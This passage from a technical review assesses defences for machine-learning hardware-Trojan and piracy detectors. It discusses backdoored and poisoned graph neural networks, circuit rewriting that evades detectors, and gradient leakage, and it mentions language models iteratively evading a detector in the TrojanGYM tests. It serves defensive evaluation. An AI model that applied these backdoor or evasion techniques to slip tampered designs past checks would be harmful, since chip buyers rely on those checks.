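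It is less clear that a buyer would accept the tampered model, because *GRAFT* gives no separate figure for the model's accuracy on unaltered circuits, which is what an acceptance test measures. *GRAFT* reports a "backdoor accuracy" of 17–25% for piracy and about 30% for Trojans, but this is accuracy on circuits that contain the pattern, where a low figure means that the attack worked. *PoisonedGNN* uses the same term for accuracy on unaltered circuits.

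The piracy figures are also hard to reconcile. About two-thirds of the pairs in the dataset contain different circuits, so a model that labelled every pair with the pattern as different would be right about 67% of the time. An accuracy of 17–25% would make sense if most of the tested pairs were copies, but *GRAFT* doesn't say that they were.

The altered circuits gave the same outputs as the originals on 100,000 test inputs. This suggests that ordinary functional tests wouldn't expose the pattern, though it doesn't prove that the circuits are equivalent. *GRAFT* also argues that its patterns look more like legitimate logic than *PoisonedGNN*'s do, but it tests no defences and doesn't measure how easily a reviewer or a tool could find either kind.

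### Voting over parts of the circuit

*PoisonedGNN* tested two defences. One, called randomised smoothing, runs the detector on random parts of a circuit instead of the whole and takes the majority result. Most of the parts should lack the secret pattern, so the pattern shouldn't change the outcome.

The researchers drew 20 samples from each test circuit, each containing ten random nodes and everything within two connections of them. With voting across the samples, both the clean and the tampered detectors passed every circuit as Trojan-free, because the samples didn't contain the Trojans. The attack's success rate was still 100%, but this means little because the detectors passed everything.

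Larger samples might work better, but the method has a basic problem with Trojans, which are also small parts of a circuit. If a Trojan appeared in a fifth of the samples, it would appear in more than half of 20 samples less than 0.1% of the time. The patterns in these experiments were 20–50% the size of the circuit, far larger than a typical Trojan, so voting would tend to lose the Trojan before it lost the pattern.

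Another defence, NeuralCleanse, checks whether an unusually small change can move inputs into a particular class, which may be a sign of a backdoor. *PoisonedGNN* did not test it but predicts that it would do badly, because the size of the pattern that triggers the backdoor varies from circuit to circuit. Earlier work on graph neural networks found that NeuralCleanse gave no result or a wrong one for this reason.

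A buyer can also test how easily a detector's verdicts change. *Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists* (Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2026) presents a way to do this using only the model's inputs and outputs, so it would work on a model from an outside supplier. The method measures general fragility and would probably miss a backdoor unless a test input happened to resemble the secret pattern that triggers it.

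### Retraining on clean circuits

The other defence that *PoisonedGNN* tested was to continue training the tampered model on clean circuits only. The researchers retrained models that had learned the largest pattern from the largest share of altered data. This retraining lasted either 50 epochs (passes through the training data) or 200, as in the original training.

| Base circuit | Attack success before retraining | After 50 epochs | After 200 epochs |
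|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| PIC | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RS232 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Full retraining removed the backdoor from two of the three models, and the shorter version removed it from none. *PoisonedGNN* doesn't explain why RS232 was different. It also gives no accuracy figures for the retrained models, so removing the backdoor may have reduced accuracy. The attack success rate appears to count the clean test circuit as well as the infected ones. If so, a rate of 0% means that the retrained model flagged the clean circuit too, and a model that flagged every circuit would get the same rate.

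*PoisonedGNN* notes that retraining can be expensive, and that a company with the resources to do it may not need an outside service. GNN4TJ should be inexpensive to retrain, since it has two layers and trains on about two dozen circuits. An integrator would do better to train a detector of this size itself than to repair one it doesn't trust. Cost would be a more serious obstacle for a detector built on a large language model.

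Both options require clean training data. If the backdoor came from a downloaded collection, retraining on that collection would reintroduce it.

### Optimising the circuit before scoring it

The most promising countermeasure uses the fact that the patterns in *PoisonedGNN* don't change what a circuit does. This property was meant to help the attacker, but it also means that synthesis removes the patterns as redundant logic. The researchers synthesized RTL designs with and without the pattern for a 22 nm process and got identical netlists. The finished chip would therefore contain the Trojan but no trace of the pattern that had helped to hide it.

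A buyer can use the same step to remove the pattern before running the detector, as a simple way of standardising the circuit. Two identical netlists produce the same graph, so a detector that gives consistent results must give them the same verdict, even if someone tampered with its training. *PoisonedGNN* acknowledges that optimising suspicious circuits first is a possible countermeasure, and its developers plan to look for patterns that would survive it.

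The drawback is that GNN4TJ was built for RTL, so after synthesis the buyer would need a detector trained on netlists. Yasaei, Chen and colleagues found that such detectors can miss more Trojans. The buyer should also run the optimisation itself, because a vendor's netlist may come from a tool configured to keep redundant logic.

If a company trains its own detector on outside data, it can optimise the training circuits as well, to remove patterns of this kind before training. It would still have to check the labels, since removing the pattern from an infected circuit doesn't correct a label that marks it as clean.

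The synthesis test covered only RTL designs, not the netlists in the piracy experiment. *GRAFT*'s patterns also leave a circuit's function unchanged, so synthesis may remove them too, but the paper does not report testing this.

### Whether flagging individual gates helps

GNN4TJ and GNN4IP base their output on the whole circuit, so a pattern anywhere in it can affect the result. In a node-level detector with two rounds of message passing, a pattern more than two connections away from a Trojan gate cannot affect how that gate is classified. *PoisonedGNN* gives this as a reason to expect node-level detectors to resist its attack, but leaves testing this to future work.

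Alrahis and Sinanoglu, who also worked on *PoisonedGNN*, state that BadGNN applies to node-level detectors as well, though they tested it only on GNN4TJ. This is compatible with *PoisonedGNN*, because altered training data can only work through the information the detector uses about each gate, whereas BadGNN's second model can process the whole circuit and override the results for individual gates. A node-level detector may therefore help a buyer who gets only training data from outside, but it gives much less protection to one who gets the complete detector from a supplier.

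### What shared training can reveal

Companies that are short of data could use federated learning to train a model together without handing their designs to one service. Each participant trains on its own data and shares only gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model's weights, or updates calculated from them. In *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried this on dividing chip images into their parts, a task in reverse engineering. The shared model did better than one trained on a single participant's data, but an attacker could use the gradients to reconstruct private training data.

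Gradients can reveal a lot about the data because they depend directly on it. In a simplified example, a classifier receives the embedding (3, 4) from one circuit. The gradient for each row of weights in its first layer is a multiple of that embedding, such as (0.3, 0.4), so it reveals the embedding's direction. *GraphDLG* (2026) shows that an attacker can recover the pooled embedding of a private graph from such gradients, then use it to reconstruct the graph and its node features. The attacker also needs some other graphs to learn from. The method is for graphs in general, not circuits specifically.

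Recovering a full netlist this way would be much harder. One earlier attack on graph neural networks recovered 85% of graphs with around 25 nodes, while RS232, the smallest of GNN4TJ's base circuits, has 668 nodes. *DECIFR* (2026) also studies how gradients can leak circuit information in federated learning.

Even a partial reconstruction can be commercially useful. From reconstructed chip images, an attacker can distinguish metal layers from the diffusion layers that contain the transistors, and a 32 nm chip from a 90 nm one. A competitor in the same training group could use this to learn which manufacturing process a company has chosen for an unannounced product. Federated learning doesn't prevent poisoning either, because participants can't inspect each other's training circuits.

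## Choosing countermeasures and judging a claim of robustness

A company that trains its own detector on trusted circuits faces little risk from poisoning, but an attacker can still rewrite a circuit to fool the finished model. There are several defences against this kind of evasion, and most work better against piracy than against Trojans.

### Training on altered circuits

Adversarial training adds altered, correctly labelled circuits to the training data. The most detailed test on netlists is *R-HTDetector* (Hasegawa, Hidano and colleagues, 2022), which used this method to harden an ordinary neural network that labels each net as normal or Trojan. The network uses 51 measurements of a net's surroundings, such as how many registers lie within five levels of it, and has no message passing.

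For a tenth of the Trojan nets in each training batch, the software replaced nearby gates with equivalent ones, kept the replacements that lowered the model's score the most, and trained on the result. For the test, the team altered four or five gates per netlist in three slightly different ways. They used 14 Trust-Hub netlists and 15 from TRIT-TC, a collection with automatically inserted Trojans.

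| | Trust-Hub: ordinary | Trust-Hub: hardened | TRIT-TC: ordinary | TRIT-TC: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan nets found, unaltered | 75.2% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 94.9% |
| Trojan nets found, altered | 42–50% | 78–86% | 32–33% | 74–80% |
| Clean nets passed | 96.8% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 85.3% |

The hardened model did much better on altered Trojans, but part of the gain came from flagging more nets of every kind. On the unaltered TRIT-TC netlists, the rates for individual circuits imply that it found 81 of the 86 Trojan nets, up from 66, while false alarms rose from about 950 to about 3,380. The share of flags that were correct fell from 6.5% to 2.3%.

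The attacker also probably didn't target the hardened model. The paper says in one place that the attacker worked against the ordinary model, and in another that each model was tested on circuits altered to fool that model. The percentages support the first version. Under the three attacks on one netlist, s35932-T100, the ordinary model's percentages fit 9 of 26, 9 of 24 and 17 of 25 Trojan nets, and the hardened model's fit 12 of 26, 13 of 24 and 20 of 25. The totals are the same for both models. They would probably differ if the attacker had searched against each model separately, so both models seem to have received the same altered circuits.

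Hasegawa and colleagues offer a proof that the hardened model identifies every circuit their attack can produce. The proof assumes that training succeeded completely around each example, and detection rates of 74–86% show that it didn't. The training and the test also used the same 16 kinds of gate replacement, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who rebuilds the whole circuit.

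The strengthened GNN4TJ from *TrojanGYM* is the closest successor for graph neural networks, although its extra training circuits contained new Trojans that weren't chosen to fool it. A single model trained on the larger set detected none of the 14 infected designs from an earlier attack, and Sreekumar and colleagues detected seven only by combining four models. *Adversarially Robust Hardware Trojan Detection with Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Ghimire, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses side-channel analysis, so it doesn't fill the gap for netlists.

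Computing time is another limit. Gohil and colleagues note that resynthesizing a large circuit can take several minutes. At two minutes each, making one altered version of each of 4,420 large designs (the number in *TrojanGYM*'s training set) would keep one machine busy for about six days, and training requires new altered versions as the model learns.

### Rebuilding every circuit before scoring it

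A buyer can also resynthesize each incoming netlist with the same library and settings used for the training circuits, then run the detector on the result. This removes differences caused by the supplier's tools and some deliberate ones, such as the patterns it removed in *PoisonedGNN*. The attacker also no longer controls exactly which gates the detector receives.

The ideal description of a circuit would be a canonical form, which is identical for any two equivalent circuits. A truth table is canonical and has only eight rows for a full adder, but for a circuit with 64 inputs, a single output column would need about 2.3 million terabytes. Binary decision diagrams, a more compact canonical form, work well for many circuits but become enormous for others, including multipliers. If every circuit could be converted quickly to a canonical form, engineers could prove two circuits equivalent by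 converting both and comparing the results, but no known method proves equivalence quickly in all cases.

Practical tools therefore use a partly standardized form, such as the and-inverter graph. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, convert every netlist to this form and report that the computation their detector needs grows in proportion to the number of connections. The abstract describes tests of scale and of how well the detector separates Trojan nodes from benign ones but, despite the paper's title, no tests on circuits altered to evade detection.

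Even with only one type of gate, there are many ways to build the same function. Three two-input AND gates can combine four signals in 15 ways, and 63 of them can combine 64 signals in more than 10^105 ways. Synthesis software restructures many of these arrangements, but it applies rules to the structure it receives, so different starting points often lead to different results.

Rebuilding can also make a Trojan harder to locate. Nader Tehrani and colleagues point out that synthesis shares and restructures logic until a Trojan blends in with the circuit around it, and that one RTL Trojan can take many forms at gate level. A detector that labels individual gates would need training on circuits rebuilt in the same way.

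A buyer who scores the rebuilt netlist should also manufacture from it, after the usual checks. Otherwise, anything the software removed before scoring will still be in the chip.

Another option is to give the detector information that rewriting doesn't change. Alrahis and colleagues describe a graph neural network for identifying sub-circuits that became more accurate on rewritten circuits when its developers added features based on function. One feature groups functions that differ only in the order of their inputs or in inversions, so AND, NAND, OR and NOR all fall in the same group.

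A useful feature for detecting Trojans is how often a signal is 1, because replacing the gates that produce the signal with equivalent ones doesn't change it. A trigger signal that is 1 for only one in 2^64 inputs stays that rare. For this reason, Hasegawa and colleagues suggest combining such measures with structural ones, though they warn that an attacker may design a trigger that switches more often. Such small frequencies are also difficult to estimate by simulation.

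### Comparing what two circuits do

For piracy, the strongest response to a rewritten copy is to check its function instead of its structure. Every altered copy in the AttackGNN and NetDeTox experiments had to behave like the original, so an equivalence checker with access to the original should identify all of them, however low GNN4IP scored them. The check would also take little computation for the small benchmark circuits in those experiments.

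Commercial checkers first pair up corresponding points in the two netlists. According to *Red Teaming Methodology for Design Obfuscation*, one such tool, Cadence Conformal, pairs registers, input and output pins, and unconnected pins. The checker then tries to prove that the logic feeding each pair is the same. A complete proof shows whether two circuits are equivalent, but not whether one was copied from the other.

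A thief who changes the function slightly, or takes only part of a design, will not produce an equivalent circuit. If a copied full adder inverts its carry output, the correct verdict is "not equivalent", even though the sum is unchanged. The result for each pair of points is more informative than the overall verdict. *Red Teaming Methodology for Design Obfuscation* (2025) tested a protected circuit for the SHA-256 hash function and found that extra logic and pins left some points unmatched, but every point inside the original block was still matched. *Library-Attack* (2025) also used Conformal's similarity scores to compare protected circuits with a library of known designs.

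This becomes much harder when the points no longer correspond. Synthesis can move registers across gates to improve speed, which changes what each register holds. If a stolen block sits inside a larger design, the assessor also has to find its boundary and work out which wires are its inputs. Ten unlabelled inputs can be paired with ten others in 3,628,800 ways. Engineers can quickly rule out most pairings, but too many may remain for a large block.

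An owner who suspects that a specific design is a copy should run an equivalence check on it even if a learned detector gives it a low score. In a search through thousands of designs, checking every one this way may be too slow. But a learned detector used to choose which designs to check would leave out the copies that an attacker had altered to fool it.

### Guarantees against a limited number of changes

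Certified robustness relies on proof instead of testing. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) divides a graph into parts so that each added or deleted edge affects only one of them. A classifier labels every part, and the majority label becomes the verdict. Suppose the classifier labels 70 of 101 parts "infected" and 31 "clean". Changing 19 edges can switch at most 19 labels, which leaves a majority of 51 to 50, so no set of 19 edge changes can alter the verdict.

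The guarantee also covers added nodes and altered features. On general graph data, about 60% of whole-graph verdicts were correct and provably stayed correct after any ten changes. For verdicts on individual nodes, the figure was about 70% after 200 changes. These experiments did not test the method on netlists, but the limits of ten and 200 changes already show that applying it there would be difficult.

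Replacing one AND gate with a NAND and an inverter counts as at least three changes: a new gate type, an added node and a deleted wire. A guarantee for ten changes therefore covers at most three such replacements. NetDeTox increased the number of gates by at least 81% on average, which would add more than 300 gates to a 400-gate circuit. Gohil and colleagues note that existing certificates cover changes to individual nodes and edges, while their attack can change the entire graph.

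A useful certificate for circuits would have to hold for every equivalent circuit, however different its gates. A guarantee based on voting has the same weakness as the randomised smoothing in *PoisonedGNN*, because a small Trojan may appear in too few parts to decide the vote.

### Limiting queries and scores

*TrojanGYM* gives a rough estimate of how much a query limit helps. On the first attempt, 12.5% of the infected designs evaded the detector, and after up to four attempts with feedback, 36% did. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share rose from 12.5% to 69%. Allowing only one submission would have prevented most of the successful evasions in this experiment, though one in eight designs would still have evaded the detector.

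A limit this strict is practical for a buyer who runs the detector privately and tells the supplier only whether it accepts the block. It is much less practical for a commercial service, because Wang and colleagues needed so few queries that a limit strict enough to stop their attack would also inconvenience honest customers. Neither kind of limit helps if the attacker can download the same model.

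Hiding scores also hurts honest users, because an engineer reviewing a flagged gate needs to know why it was flagged. Hasegawa and colleagues assume that attackers can see scores because guidelines on trustworthy AI encourage developers to explain their systems' decisions. One compromise is to give scores and reasons to the buyer's own engineers and withhold them from suppliers.

### How fragile an accurate model can be

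At the DATE 2026 conference, Karn and colleagues presented a study of how easily small changes to a circuit model's input alter its predictions. They inserted three kinds of Trojan, based on Trust-Hub templates, into two sets of benchmark circuits and trained a two-layer graph neural network for each task. They then put the models on a cloud service and measured how changing the numbers that describe each gate affected the predictions.

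| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan detection, single gates | 100% | 16% | 84% |
| Trojan detection, parts of circuits | 99.0% | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Trojan detection, whole circuits | 92.9% | 64.3% | 28.6% |
| Identifying gate types | 92.3% | 69.3% | 30.7% |

A version of TrojanSAINT classified every unaltered whole circuit correctly, but it was also the most fragile model, and 93% of its verdicts changed when the circuits were altered. Its output was about four times as sensitive to small changes at Trojan gates as at clean ones. No design was best throughout, and the team's own model did worse than the two earlier designs on single gates.

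These results are a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures, but they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed. Karn and colleagues changed the model's numerical inputs directly, without building circuits that would produce them. If gate types are coded as 0s and 1s, changing one type into another is a move of about 1.4, but the single-gate test allowed a total change of 5, so some of the altered inputs may describe gates that can't exist. The whole-circuit test had only 14 circuits, so the fall in accuracy from 92.9% to 64.3% represents four circuits.

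The study also estimated the smallest change that would alter each prediction. For single gates the estimate was 20, even though changes of up to 5 altered 84% of those predictions. The most likely explanation is that the search behind the estimate was too weak to find changes that a better search found easily. A high robustness score can therefore be the result of a weak search.

### What an adaptive evaluation requires

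The evaluator has to attack the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified and restricted only by the threat model. Any later change to the defence requires a new attack.

The same paper recommends trying many attacks and counting the worst result for each example. Suppose two attacks each evade a detector on 30% of circuits, but on different ones. Testing each attack separately gives a detection rate of 70%. An attacker who can choose between them evades the detector on 60% of circuits, so the correct detection rate is 40%.

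Other defences have often failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, reviewed 49 published defences and designed attacks for seven of the most popular. Most of the seven were no better, or only slightly better, than an undefended model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 defences whose developers had attempted such adaptive tests themselves. They concluded that nobody can automate this testing because each defence needs its own attack.

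A test of a circuit detector should assume that the attacker knows about any resynthesis step, the number of models that vote, and the cut-off, and can rebuild the whole circuit as long as it still works. The evaluator should also measure false alarms at the same cut-off, on circuit families absent from the detector's training data. An outside team should run the attack, since the developers have little incentive to break their own product.

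No published detector of copied designs or Trojans appears to have passed such a test. R-HTDetector was probably tested only on circuits altered to fool a different model. The test of the strengthened GNN4TJ was closer to what is needed, because the attacking language models received the detector's output and tried again. But the detector's own developers ran that test, and about 60% of the working designs evaded detection.

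### Working through a vendor's claim

Suppose a vendor offers a Trojan detector that labels whole netlists and advertises it as "98% accurate, 95% robust". The vendor, its answers and all the figures below are invented.

The assessor first asks which designs the vendor withheld from training. The vendor says it tested 200 designs, 180 infected and 20 clean, chosen at random from its collection. Many of them therefore had designs from the same family in the training data. This kind of overlap inflated the scores in the family study by Xiao and colleagues. The assessor asks for a new test with whole families withheld and for separate results on clean designs.

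| Test | Infected designs caught | Clean designs passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's original test | 180 of 180 | 16 of 20 | 98% |
| Whole families withheld | 162 of 180 | 12 of 20 | 87% |
| Always answering "infected" | 180 of 180 | 0 of 20 | 90% |

On unfamiliar families, the detector is less accurate than a program that flags everything. It is still somewhat useful because it passes 60% of clean designs, but "98% accurate" was a poor description of it.

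Next, the assessor asks who trained the model and learns that a contractor did, using a public collection of circuits and some from customers. Testing can't rule out a backdoor, so the buyer asks for the training code and data so that it can retrain the model itself. If the vendor refuses, the buyer should not use the detector's verdict to decide whether to accept a block.

The "95% robust" figure means that the detector caught 95 of 100 infected designs after the vendor changed up to five gates in each. A real supplier could rebuild the entire block and try many versions. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker with 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The vendor also assumed that attackers couldn't see the detector's scores, but anyone can buy the product and see them.

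The assessor then asks whether the attacker in the test knew about the defence. The vendor had made the altered circuits to fool last year's model, then added adversarial training and tested the new model on the same circuits. The 95% therefore measures how well the new model resists attacks designed for the old one. The vendor needs to commission a new attack on the current product and report the worst result for each design.

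The false-alarm rate determines whether the buyer can use the detector. Suppose the buyer checks 500 blocks a year and one is infected. At the rates in the second test, the detector would flag about 200 clean blocks, and a flagged block would have less than a 0.5% chance of being infected. The assessor confirms that both advertised figures come from the same model at the same cut-off, because a vendor could quote accuracy at a cautious setting and robustness at an aggressive one.

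The last question is what independent check supports each verdict. For a flagged block, an engineer can look for signals that almost never switch, apply rules for known Trojans such as LoRD's, and try to prove that secret data can't reach an output. A "clean" verdict gets no such check unless the buyer arranges one. If the supplier also delivered RTL, an equivalence check can show whether the netlist matches it, but not whether the RTL is clean.

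Given these answers, the vendor could truthfully advertise that its detector caught 90% of unaltered infected designs from unfamiliar families, wrongly flagged 40% of clean ones, and has not been tested against an attacker who knew how it worked.
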